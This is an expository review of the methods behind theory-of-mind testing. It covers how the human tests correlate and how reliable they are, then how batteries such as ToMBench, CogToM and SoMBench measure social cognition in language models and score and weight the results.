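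Warnell and Redcay, quoted in Butterfill's *Folk Psychologies and Social Cognition* (2022), suggest that adults' understanding of other minds may emerge from varied skills in combination with certain social contexts. If so, there may be no single ability for a test to measure. But low correlations between tests can also have other causes, such as tests that don't measure what they are meant to measure or whose scores are too noisy to correlate with other scores.

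### Passing without thinking about anyone's mind

In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state. They propose that a test should require the participant to represent a mental state that differs from their own, and that simpler processes, such as recognising an emotion, should not be enough to answer correctly. In *What is theory of mind?*, Navarro (2022) used both criteria to choose tests.

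The director task seems to meet both criteria. In Navarro's version, the participant sees eight objects in the compartments of a shelf. A figure called the director stands behind the shelf and can't see into some of the compartments. The director asks for "the small cup". If the smallest cup is hidden from the director, the director must mean a different one. Adults chose correctly in only 59 per cent of these trials, compared with 94 per cent when no hidden object fit the request.

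However, a participant can get every trial right without thinking about what the director sees, by following the rule "ignore whatever is in a blocked compartment". The task's control condition, which has no director, uses a similar rule: the participant has to ignore objects in compartments with a red background.

The Eyes Test allows a different shortcut. Participants can choose "scared" because they associate the word with wide-open eyes. The test doesn't require them to consider what the person in the photograph believes or wants, or to distinguish that person's state of mind from their own.

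None of this shows that people take the shortcuts. Many participants in the director task probably do think about what the director can see. But two people may get the same score by using different abilities, and this alone would weaken the task's correlation with other tests.

### The dispute over low agreement

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, draw the stronger conclusion that the lack of agreement between tests "undermines the core construct validity of theory of mind". Across 27 samples, they report an average correlation of only 0.089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test, so scores on one account for less than 1 per cent of the variance in the other. They also list studies in which the Eyes Test had no significant correlation with faux pas, hinting or false-belief tasks. They think many of the tests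 depend heavily on language, and cite evidence that vocabulary can account for more than three quarters of the variance in Strange Stories scores.

The list of non-significant results is weaker evidence than the average. In a sample of 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so small studies will often miss a modest link. Some studies find a link. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, the Eyes Test correlated at 0.42 with the Strange Stories, but it also correlated at 0.35 with the Physical Stories, the non-social control. The sample mixed children with adults, who did better on the Eyes Test, so age may account for part of both figures.

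A blog post, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, replies that the tests target different skills. Recognising an emotion from a pair of eyes differs from explaining why a character in a story lied, and there is little reason to expect people to be equally good at both. The tests could still draw on a common social ability, with verbal skill or a habit of avoiding eye contact obscuring the connection. The post also wrongly says that Gernsbacher and Yergeau leave out the most closely related pair, the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. They cite two studies of that pair and report no significant correlation, particularly after accounting for language comprehension.

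The reply is a fair defence of the individual tests, but if they target different skills, none of them can stand in for theory of mind as a whole. A common ability could still exist, but its influence on scores would have to be minor. If two tests shared nothing but this ability, and each correlated 0.3 with it, the tests would correlate 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with each other, which is about what Gernsbacher and Yergeau found. The ability would then account for only 9 per cent of the variation in scores on either test.

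### Where the tests do agree

False-belief tasks for young children are the main exception. *Foundations of theory of mind and its development in early childhood* (Rakoczy, 2022) reports that at around age four, children begin to pass several tasks that look very different, and that their scores on these tasks are highly correlated. One is the familiar story in which somebody moves an object. In another, the child handles an eraser that looks like a walnut and has to say both what it is and what it looks like. A third uses an object that is both a pen and a rattle. A character sees the pen go into one box, then hears a rattle moving to another box without knowing that it is the same object, and the child has to say where the character will look for the pen. All these tasks require the child to understand that the same thing can appear differently from different points of view.

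Part of this agreement may reflect general development, since children improve at many things between three and five. Rakoczy's review gives evidence that language and self-control both contribute. *Theory of Mind and diverse intelligences in 4-year-olds* (2020) controls for age by studying children of the same age. False-belief scores and mothers' reports of their children's social skills were still related, but the social factor they formed correlated 0.66 with verbal intelligence.

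Implicit tasks, which record what young children do without asking them a question, give very different results. In anticipatory-looking tasks, for example, an eye tracker records whether an infant looks towards the place where a mistaken character is about to search. Early results suggested that infants keep track of beliefs, but many later studies failed to repeat them, including a larger study by the team behind one of the most influential original studies. In one large replication, only two of many conditions reproduced the effect. In at least one of these, the correct answer was accidentally the same in training and in the test, so participants may have just got used to looking at one side. The effects disappeared when the researchers removed such flaws. Rakoczy reports no systematic correlations between different types of implicit task, or even between different tasks of the same type.

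There is therefore better evidence that explicit false-belief tasks measure one ability than that theory-of-mind tests in general do. But that evidence covers only one kind of understanding at the age when children acquire it, so we can infer little from it about whether adults who are good at spotting a faux pas are also good at taking a hint.

### Theory of mind and intelligence

Navarro gave 203 American adults nine online tests to check whether theory-of-mind tests correlate more strongly with each other than with intelligence tests. Three were theory-of-mind tests: the director task, the Eyes Test and the Short Stories Questionnaire, in which readers pick out remarks that could upset a character. Three used letters, numbers and visual patterns to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other three measured crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge,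 with questions about synonyms, antonyms and general facts. The averages below come from the correlations Navarro reports.

| Pairs of tests | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both measure acquired knowledge | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
| Both measure problem-solving | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| Both measure theory of mind | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Theory of mind with problem-solving | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
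| Theory of mind with acquired knowledge | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.33 |

Scores on the theory-of-mind tests correlated slightly more with scores on the problem-solving tests than with each other. This is partly because Navarro picked tests that were as varied as possible. Scores on three kinds of false-belief story would probably have correlated more strongly. But researchers who use the director task or the Eyes Test to measure theory of mind assume that such varied tests have more in common than these did.

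Navarro then used factor analysis, which explains correlations between tests with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. On one common index of fit, 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum. A model with one factor for all nine tests scored 0.73. A model that grouped the theory-of-mind tests with the problem-solving tests scored 0.88. A model with a separate theory-of-mind factor at first produced correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. It scored 0.89 after Navarro let the Eyes Test count towards both theory of mind and problem-solving.

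Navarro concludes that theory of mind is more than a by-product of intelligence but is not a single ability. The second claim has better support, because the case for a separate theory-of-mind factor rests on a difference of 0.01 and an adjustment made after seeing the data.

Other studies find a single factor. Browne (2016) found that one factor was enough to explain scores on tests of emotion processing and theory of mind, both in people with schizophrenia and in healthy adults, and that this factor was related to social functioning. Tests can also share a factor for reasons largely unrelated to understanding minds. In *Judging meaning*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, two tests that could be taken for theory-of-mind tests shared a factor with tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories. The researchers thought it implausible that this factor was theory of mind.

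### How reliable the tests are

Low correlations can also come from noise. A test score reflects something stable about the person plus chance, such as a lucky guess or a lapse of attention. Chance effects on one test are unrelated to those on another, so noisier tests correlate more weakly, even if they measure the same ability.

Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

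corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests correlate 0.20 and have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, their correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.20 / 0.548, or about 0.37. By the same formula, two tests with these reliabilities would be expected to correlate only about 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

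Values this low are common. The Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE) aimed to find tests good enough for clinical trials in schizophrenia. Its final study, Pinkham, Harvey and Penn's *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation* (2017), gave eight tests to 218 patients and 154 healthy adults, most of whom took them again two to four weeks later. The table gives the correlation between the two sittings. An asterisk marks the two tests that used a different version at each sitting.

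| Test | What the participant does | Patients | Healthy adults | Verdict for clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Lysaker Emotion Recognition Task | Names the emotion an actor shows on video | 0.81 | 0.62 | Acceptable |
| Penn Emotion Recognition Test | Names the emotion in a photograph of a face | 0.71 | 0.68 | Acceptable |
| Hinting task | Explains what a speaker is hinting at | 0.70 | 0.51 | Acceptable |
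| Eyes Test | Chooses a word for a pair of eyes | 0.81 | 0.72 | Acceptable with reservations |
| The Awareness of Social Inferences Test* | Detects lies and sarcasm on video | 0.64 | 0.53 | Acceptable with reservations |
| Intentionality Bias Task | Decides whether an action was deliberate | 0.59 | 0.51 | Acceptable with reservations |
| Mini Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity | Interprets brief clips of faces, voices and gestures | 0.72 | 0.66 | Not recommended |
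| Social Attribution Task* | Answers questions about shapes that act out a story | 0.57 | 0.55 | Not recommended |

The Eyes Test shows why reliability is not enough. It was among the most reliable of the eight, but its scores correlated 0.63 with vocabulary in patients and 0.47 in healthy adults, even though Pinkham and colleagues had put definitions of the words on the screen. It also did not independently predict how well patients functioned. The hinting task was less reliable but helped predict patients' social competence, even after the researchers accounted for memory, attention and the other social tests. Everyday functioning was harder to predict. All the useful social tests together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings by people who knew the patients, or 17 per cent when the raters were mental health professionals.

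Noise accounts for some of the disagreement between theory-of-mind tests, but probably not most of it. Navarro's three tests had reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.72, based on how well the items within each test agreed. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations between the three tests from 0.17–0.24 to 0.25–0.33, and the correlation between the Eyes Test and the visual-pattern test from 0.41 to 0.54. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's average correlation of 0.089 would rise to only 0.18 if both tests had a reliability of 0.50. For the true correlation to be 0.70, both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.13.

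Correcting for unreliability also magnifies sampling error. In a study of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.38. If the two tests have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the correction widens this interval to 0.01 to 0.70, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

### The reliability paradox

Healthy adults had lower test-retest reliability than patients on all eight SCOPE tests, probably in part because they differed less from one another. Reliability depends on how large the real differences between people are relative to measurement error, so when people have nearly the same ability, small errors can change their ranking.

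Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) report in *The reliability paradox* that experimental tasks that produce an effect in almost every study are often poor measures of how people differ. In the Stroop task, for example, people are slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The effect is easy to reproduce, but someone who shows a large effect one day may well show a small one the next.

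A task can have a dependable average effect but low reliability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task slows people down by 30 milliseconds on average, and the noise in each person's score has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. If people's true effects have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.20. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 40, reliability rises to 40² / (40² + 20²) = 0.80, but the wider spread of individual results makes the average effect harder to detect. As *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* points out, experimenters who favour tasks with dependable effects may therefore be selecting tasks on which people differ little.

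The same problem may affect tasks that measure how much another person's point of view interferes with one's own. *Does interference between self and other perspectives in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2019) compared the director task with a simpler perspective-taking task in 142 adults. Both tasks produced interference, but the size of the effect in one was unrelated to its size in the other. The researchers conclude that the interference does not come from a single process. They may be right, but such effects are usually differences between two scores, which tend to be noisy, and that noise could hide a relationship between the tasks.

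Better task design can make scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* modified Stroop-type tasks and got reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials per task. Stricter marking is less certain to help. *Measuring mentalizing* compared two ways of marking the hinting task, and the stricter one left fewer people with full marks but did not make the scores more reliable.

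### Knowing the person

Even a reliable test may leave out much of what makes someone good at reading other people. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, propose that people represent other minds as well as the mental states those minds have. They call this framework Mind-space, by analogy with theories of how people represent faces. In this framework, whether someone guesses another person's thoughts correctly depends partly on how much they know about that person and about how people differ.

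CRAE's *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, a summary of later work on the framework, gives the example of someone who knows that a party guest is an introvert and can therefore predict that the guest will enjoy the party less than an extrovert would. For the same reason, people should read their friends better than they read strangers. Most standard tests provide almost no information about their characters, so they measure only how well someone reads strangers. In the faux pas story about the curtains, for example, the reader never learns whether Jill is easily hurt.

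The framework also casts doubt on the answer keys. If an actor cries on screen, most people will say that the character is sad, but nobody knows what the actor feels. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* describes the Interview Task, which addresses this problem with recordings of mock job interviews. Participants answer questions such as how the candidate would rate their own performance, and researchers compare the answers with what the candidate reported during the recording. People can misjudge or misreport their own feelings, but their reports are still a better standard than the majority opinion used to score the Eyes Test.

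### What this means for a battery

A battery (several different tests given to the same subjects) that includes these tests also has their problems. The most obvious risk is adding up results from the false-belief, hinting, faux pas and Strange Stories tests into a total score, which assumes that they measure one thing. The evidence from adults gives little support for that assumption. It is safer to report each test separately unless the subjects' own scores show that the tests measure the same thing.

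For the same reason, a battery needs more than one test of each skill it is meant to measure. If it has only one test of faux pas, a low score could reflect trouble with either faux pas or the test's format. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* recommends dividing theory of mind into narrower components and matching tests to them. A battery also needs tests of vocabulary and non-social reasoning, because scores on Navarro's theory-of-mind tests correlated with scores on such tests at least as strongly as they correlated with each other.

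Reliability figures from people do not apply to language models. Tests will look reliable in a study that includes both very small and very large models, because their scores will be far apart, but the same tests may barely separate leading models that all score near the maximum. The correlations between tests will change as well, so only results from models can show whether their scores converge.

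## How a battery of social-cognition tests is built and scored

A researcher who builds a battery has to choose the abilities, write the items, find people to compare the models with, and decide how to mark the answers and report the scores. Any of these decisions can change the conclusion about a model. The 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues is a good example because the team wrote new items, tested people on the same stories, and ran further experiments when two of the scores made no sense. The results are out of date because the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B) date from 2023, but the methods are still worth copying.

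Four other batteries help to show the trade-offs in these choices. EPITOME (Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen, 2024) consists of six experiments. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has eight tasks intended to cover 31 abilities. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks and was run on 22 models, including GPT-5.1. SoMBench, from the ZenGen Team's *ZenGen* (2026), has 71 kinds of task, and the team ran it on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

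| Battery | Size | How the respondent answers | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 five-test battery | 5 tests, 62 stories | In their own words | About 50 people per test |
| EPITOME | 6 experiments | Differs between experiments | People who took the same experiment |
| ToMBench | 8 tasks, 2,860 questions | Picks one option | 20 graduate students |
| CogToM | 46 tasks, 8,513 questions | Picks one of four options | Agreement between annotators |
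| SoMBench | 71 kinds of task, 3,481 questions | Four formats, including free answers | Other models |

### Choosing abilities and writing items

Strachan and colleagues chose tests of false belief, irony, faux pas and hinting, along with the Strange Stories. Psychologists had already used all five, and they range in difficulty from hints, which people find fairly easy, to misdirection and double bluff. All are short written stories, so the battery barely tests whether a model can work out what people see or want.

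The bigger batteries start from ATOMS, the classification of children's tests described earlier, and try to cover its categories. Chen and colleagues found that the eight tasks in ToMBench covered only 19 of the 31 abilities they wanted to test, so they wrote extra questions for the other 12. They left out perception because they thought testing it required pictures. Tong and colleagues included perception in CogToM by describing the scenes in words, which led to their most striking result. They count 36 abilities in CogToM, of which EPITOME covers 13 and ToMBench covers 31.

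To guard against contamination, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories for every test except irony, keeping the logic of the published stories and changing the details. A model that had merely memorised the published stories should do worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did worse, and only on faux pas, but it had done so badly on the published stories that familiarity can hardly be the reason. People and LLaMA2-70B both scored higher on the new hinting stories than on the old ones, which suggests that the model improved because the new stories were easier. The researchers acknowledge that this check is weak for false belief and faux pas, where each new story keeps the structure of the old one.

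Writing questions by hand is slow, but Chen and colleagues wrote all of theirs that way, taking ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Zhihu. For CogToM, the researchers wrote five to ten examples of each task and had GPT-5.1 produce most of the rest, which two annotators then checked. GPT-5.1 is also one of the 22 models in the study, and its answers went into the first draft of the answer key. This could have raised its score, although the open-weight model Qwen3-235B did about as well.

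Controls are easiest to add at this stage. In the five-test battery, each irony story had an ironic and a sincere version, and each respondent saw only one. The two weaker models scored below people, but for different reasons. GPT-3.5 got every sincere remark right but missed some of the ironic ones. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both kinds, so it could barely tell them apart. The faux pas test had no such control, and its scores were the hardest to interpret.

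### Finding people to compare with

Strachan and colleagues recruited 1,907 people online. The main battery compared models with 250 of them, using a separate group of about 50 for each test. The other 1,657 took part in two follow-up experiments. Because nobody took more than one test, the human data can show average scores on each test but not whether scores on different tests are correlated, such as whether people who spot a faux pas also take hints.

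One follow-up used altered false-belief stories like those in Ullman's study, and 757 people read one story each. The GPT models did badly, as they had in that study, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

A human baseline also shows how far to trust the answer key. The 20 graduate students who took ToMBench scored 97.1 per cent on the hinting task but 70 per cent on the persuasion stories, which asked how one character should persuade another. A model that scores 70 per cent on persuasion therefore matches the students, although its score is 30 points below perfect. The baseline is limited because the students worked in Chinese. Chen and colleagues also used their results to judge the models in English, relying on earlier research that found little difference between speakers of the two languages.

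CogToM replaces the human baseline with the rate at which two annotators gave the same answer. This rate helps identify ambiguous questions, but it doesn't measure how well people perform. The annotators had training and worked examples for each task, whereas the models got only the question. Two trained annotators can agree on a question that many ordinary readers would get wrong.

Some studies take their human baseline from earlier research. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* summarises one in which six models took five tests of emotional intelligence ten times each and averaged 81 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent, taken from the studies that originally validated the tests. The models' lead is large, but its exact size means little because people took the tests separately and under different conditions.

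### Repeating the test and marking the answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently the next time, so Strachan and colleagues repeated each test in 15 chats. In each chat, the model saw all the stories of one test in a row. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early irony stories than on the later ones, as if it had learned the task along the way. In a later experiment, the researchers gave every story its own chat.

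Multiple-choice tests have a different source of instability, because some models favour an option for its letter or position. For CogToM, Tong and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order and averaged the results. For ToMBench, Chen and colleagues also shuffled the options five times for most models, but took the most frequent choice as the answer. If a model picks the right option in three of the five orders, the same responses earn 0.6 of a point under CogToM's rule and a full point under ToMBench's.

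With free answers, the marking scheme matters more. The published rules for the faux pas test require correct answers to all four questions. Strachan and colleagues noticed that several people answered no when asked whether anybody had said something they shouldn't have, because they did not want to blame a speaker who had forgotten, so the researchers marked only the question about what the speaker knew. In the hinting test, they dropped the second chance that the usual rules give, which made the marking stricter for both people and models. Marking thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so the ZenGen Team had two automated judges mark SoMBench's free answers.

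A battery can also give credit for a story only if every question about it is answered correctly. When Chen and colleagues scored ToMBench this way, the gap between people and the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points, which they took as a sign that models don't fully understand the scenes. But a stricter rule widens most gaps. Suppose that every story had two questions and that mistakes on them were unrelated. People, at 85.4 per cent per question, would get both right in 0.854² = 72.9 per cent of stories, and the model, at 75.3 per cent, in 0.753² = 56.7 per cent. The gap would be 16.2 points, the same as the one they found. This is only a rough check, because ToMBench's stories average 2.6 questions each, but it suggests that poor understanding of whole scenes explains little of the increase.

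### The results test by test

The table shows how the three models did against people in the five-test battery.

| Test | Stories (published + new) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 4 + 3 | Level, near the maximum | Level, near the maximum | Level, near the maximum |
| Irony | 12, adapted | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | 10 + 6 | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
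| Strange Stories | 8 + 4 | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | 10 + 5 | Worse | Much worse, near zero | Better |

On the false-belief task alone, the three models matched people and one another, but scores differed on the other tests. GPT-4 clearly outperformed people on the Strange Stories, while its lead on irony and hinting was only just statistically significant.

The faux pas results in the last row don't fit the pattern of the others. GPT-4 beat people on three tests but did worse than they did on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model on irony, hinting and the Strange Stories, yet it answered every faux pas story correctly in 14 of its 15 runs. Either the faux pas test measures something that the other tests don't, or at least one of the scores is misleading, and the battery alone could not show which.

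### Why both faux pas scores misled

Nearly all of the GPT models' wrong answers said, like the reply about Lisa's curtains, that the story did not make clear what the speaker knew. Only two out of 349 answers said that the speaker did know. The models also readily explained why the remark would hurt.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not work out what the speaker knew.
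- They came up with the right explanation among others but could not tell which was likeliest. The researchers named this after Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay.
- They knew which explanation was likeliest but would not commit to it without proof.

To separate these possibilities, the team changed the question to ask whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. A model that could not make the inference should still fail, and one that found both explanations equally plausible should say so. GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3 per cent of items and missed the faux pas on about 9 per cent. These results indicate that the original score had evidently measured caution more than understanding.

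A model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks, so the argument still had a gap. The three-version stories that showed LLaMA2-70B's tendency to report offence also tested for this. In one of the six stories, Michael, who was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, meets Amanda, a former classmate, at a reunion. Depending on the version, she says that she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she hasn't recognised him, the second doesn't suggest either way, and the third suggests that she has. Nine hundred people read one version each, and each model answered every version 15 times.

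Both people's and GPT-4's answers followed the evidence. Compared with the neutral ending, both more often answered that the speaker did not know after the faux pas, and that she did know after the remark that implied it. GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell much more often than people did, in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral versions against 28 of 303. GPT-3.5's answers also followed the evidence, but it never answered that it was unsure.

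LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so the story had some effect on its answers. But its answers did not reliably differ between the neutral remark and one implying that the speaker knew. Its near-perfect score probably came largely from a tendency to answer "didn't know" in a test where that was always correct. The evidence that it did not distinguish the neutral and knowing versions is weak, because the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if it made no distinction as if it made one. The 90 answers per ending came from only six stories.

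GPT-4 scored low despite having the ability being tested, and LLaMA2-70B scored high though it may not have had it. GPT-4's original score is still meaningful after the follow-up, because someone who asks it a plain question about what a friend knew will get the cautious reply. Strachan and colleagues argue that this caution is a real difference from people, who must settle on the most likely explanation in order to act. They suspect that it comes from OpenAI's training against made-up answers, which is plausible but remains a guess because the model is closed.

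### What more tasks add

CogToM has 46 tasks, so it can reveal weaknesses that five tests would miss. Tong and colleagues report that the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80 per cent of the questions right, compared with 45 to 55 per cent for the Llama-2 models of 2023. Scores on emotion, desire and non-literal speech mostly fell between 80 and 95 per cent, while scores on belief and knowledge separated strong models from middling ones.

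The models did by far the worst in the perception category. In one task, the reader has to say which picture a person on the other side of an object can see. In the other, the reader has to work out how an arrangement of objects looks from someone else's position. The median score was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often chose a particular wrong option, perhaps the view from the reader's own side.

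Models also scored low on some tasks that small children pass. They averaged about 60 per cent on the yummy-yucky task, which involves predicting what another person would like to eat when their tastes differ from one's own, against about 95 per cent on a task about holding on to an interrupted wish. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on the see-know task, which involves inferring what people know and do from what they have been able to see. Tong and colleagues compare this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for small children can be hard for machines. They conclude that models probably imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language.

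The weakness in perception may well be real, since the annotators agreed on more than nine in ten of the picture questions. But two features of the test probably exaggerate it. Models had to answer with a letter and no reasoning, while a person imagining a scene from the other side of the table can take as long as they like. And GPT-5.1 could not write usable versions of the arrangement task, so the researchers swapped new nouns into five examples. That task makes up 300 of the 500 perception questions, so a model that misreads one of the five layouts may make the same mistake dozens of times.

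A low score can also result from flawed questions. Models averaged only about 50 per cent on a CogToM task about what someone would conclude from a single sense. When the questions were first drafted, the two annotators agreed just 71 per cent of the time, and a reviewer found faults in more than a quarter of them. The researchers then revised or dropped the faulty questions, but low scores on a task that trained annotators find confusing are poor evidence that models lack the ability being tested.

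### One format for every task

All 8,513 questions in CogToM have four options and one right answer. The tasks cover different abilities, but a trick that works on one, such as ruling out options that sound odd, may work on all of them. If it does, high scores on 46 tasks provide less evidence than 46 independent results would. The battery of five tests has far fewer stories, but its open-ended answers let the researchers see why GPT-4 was losing points. If GPT-4 had been limited to "yes" or "no", it might have chosen "no" and got full marks, and the researchers would have missed its caution. ToMBench gives this idea some support. Faux pas was among the tasks on which its models did best, and Chen and colleagues think this is partly because many of the questions were true-or-false.

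EPITOME falls between these two approaches. It has only six experiments, but they differ in both what they test and how people and models respond. Models matched people on several experiments and made systematic mistakes on others, especially those that require using what a speaker knows to infer what the speaker means. Chen and colleagues also found that their models did worst on one such task, scalar implicature, which requires turning words like "almost" and "some" into numbers. They note that the task also requires arithmetic, an auxiliary demand.

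SoMBench tests the effect of format directly. For each scene, the ZenGen Team wrote one item in each of four formats. Models averaged 94 per cent on questions with one right option, 56 per cent on questions with several, 64 per cent on claims to judge and 63 per cent on open-ended questions. The team concludes that models often recognise one social cue but fail to keep track of all the cues in a scene.

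Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which gives credit for a question with several right options only if the model judges every option correctly. A model that judges each of four options correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The published averages are also inconsistent. Weighted by the number of questions, the four formats average about 69 per cent, while the averages for first-person and third-person stories are 58 and 60 per cent. The gap between formats is worth taking seriously, but its exact size is unreliable.

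Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score on SoMBench, 72 per cent, and Qwen3-8B had the worst, 43 per cent. These scores don't measure how well a model would handle an ordinary conversation. About half of the questions are rewritten versions that the team selected partly because models got them wrong, and the results compare models with one another, not with people.

Benchmark builders select hard questions because the old ones no longer separate the best models. On ToMBench, GPT-4 was ten points behind people in 2024, but the best scores that the ZenGen Team recorded now exceed 90 per cent on about half of the dimensions. *AwarenessBench* (2026) keeps only the 156 ToMBench questions that at least one of three older models got wrong. This gives the best models room to improve, but the graduate students' score of 85 per cent no longer applies, because they answered a different and probably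 easier set of questions. A battery filtered in this way needs a new human baseline.

### Profiles, totals and weights

An average score across several tests can hide differences that matter when choosing between models. Suppose one model scores 95 on false belief, 95 on hinting and 35 on faux pas, while another scores 75 on all three. Both average 75. The second model is the safer choice for helping someone word a delicate message to a colleague, where the first model's weakness in faux pas is a serious problem. The first model is better for keeping track of who knows what in a detective story.

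A total is a weighted sum, in which each test score s is multiplied by a weight w and the weights add up to 1:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A simple average of n test scores is still a choice of weights, because it gives each test a weight of 1/n. Using it means assuming that the tests matter equally and that a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on another.

Averaging over questions instead of tests gives different weights again. ToMBench has 600 false-belief questions and 100 persuasion questions. A model that scores 95 on false belief and 55 on persuasion averages 75 if the two tasks count equally, but (600 × 95 + 100 × 55) / 700, or 89, if every question counts equally. Chen and colleagues weight the tasks equally in their main results, which is reasonable but makes each persuasion question count as much as six false-belief questions.

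The way a test is divided into tasks affects the total score. In CogToM, 11 of the 46 tasks are types of Strange Story, such as the lie, the white lie and the joke, and two are about perception. In a simple average over tasks, the Strange Stories would make up 24 per cent of the total and perception 4 per cent, so a model could fail every perception question and still score 96 per cent. These proportions reflect how many types of story Happé wrote, and no theory of social cognition implies them.

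A total score can make sense even if the tests do not all measure the same thing, when the weights come from a stated purpose. For example, a company that wants a model for customer complaints could reasonably double the weight of the tests on hints and irony. Without such a purpose, a profile that lists each test's score beside the human score is more informative. The ZenGen Team also prefer a profile. They argue that social ability must have several components because no model came near the maximum on any part of SoMBench, but a single weak ability would also lead to low scores on every part.

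Scores for each ability can reveal failures that a total score hides. One ability ToMBench tests is understanding that nobody can pretend to be something they have never heard of. In one example, a robot on a space station without plants sways from side to side, and the reader has to recognise that it cannot be pretending to be a flower. People got 93.3 per cent of these questions right. On the English versions, one release of GPT-4 got 26.7 per cent and another 3.3 per cent, although both scored around 70 per cent or more on the whole battery.

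Each score in a profile rests on fewer questions than a single overall score would. Some ToMBench abilities have only 20. If a model's true accuracy on such an ability is 75 per cent, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 points, so its measured score could easily fall between 56 and 94. With 100 questions, the range shrinks to between 67 and 83. CogToM's 46 tasks and 22 models produce 1,012 separate scores, and some of these will look surprising by chance. The failure on the imitation questions is too large to be due to chance, but a ten-point difference between two models on a 20-question ability isn't worth interpreting without more questions.

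## Whether different tests agree about the same models

In the five-test battery, the irony and faux pas tests ranked GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B in opposite orders. Only three models took the tests, too few to tell whether these two tests usually disagree. To find out, researchers have to give the same tests to dozens of models and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the others.

Sean Trott, Pamela Rivière and Cameron Jones ask this question in their 2026 workshop paper, *Do different theory of mind tasks for LLMs measure the same thing?* *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the point that agreement between tasks needs its own evidence. In a talk at Rutgers University, Trott (2026) said that checking convergent validity is one way to find out whether a task measures the same thing in models as in people. The low agreement between tests in adults doesn't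 show whether the tests agree in models, because models' scores may vary for quite different reasons.

### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Thirteen tests give 78 correlations. If false-belief scores correlate 0.6 with hinting scores and 0.1 with arithmetic scores, the tests show some convergent and discriminant validity. If both correlations are 0.6, the false-belief test agrees with the hinting test, but no more than it agrees with the arithmetic test.

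Factor analysis then looks for a small number of dimensions that could produce these correlations. With one factor, and with scores in standard deviations from the average, a model's score on test i is

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × f + eᵢ

where f is the model's position on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly the factor affects it), and eᵢ is everything particular to that test, including chance. As with the human tests, two tests that share nothing but the factor correlate by the product of their loadings, λ₁ × λ₂, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. When two tests correlate much more than their loadings imply, they probably share something else, and the analysis needs another factor.

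Principal component analysis is similar but leaves out the term e, so it treats a test's quirks, such as an unusual answer format, as part of the pattern to explain. With either method, researchers have to decide how many dimensions to keep. They commonly use parallel analysis, which compares the real table with tables of random numbers and keeps only the dimensions that account for more variation than their random counterparts. Researchers also have to name the dimensions, because the calculation gives only loadings. A factor on which every written test loads highly could be intelligence, reading ability or skill at following instructions.

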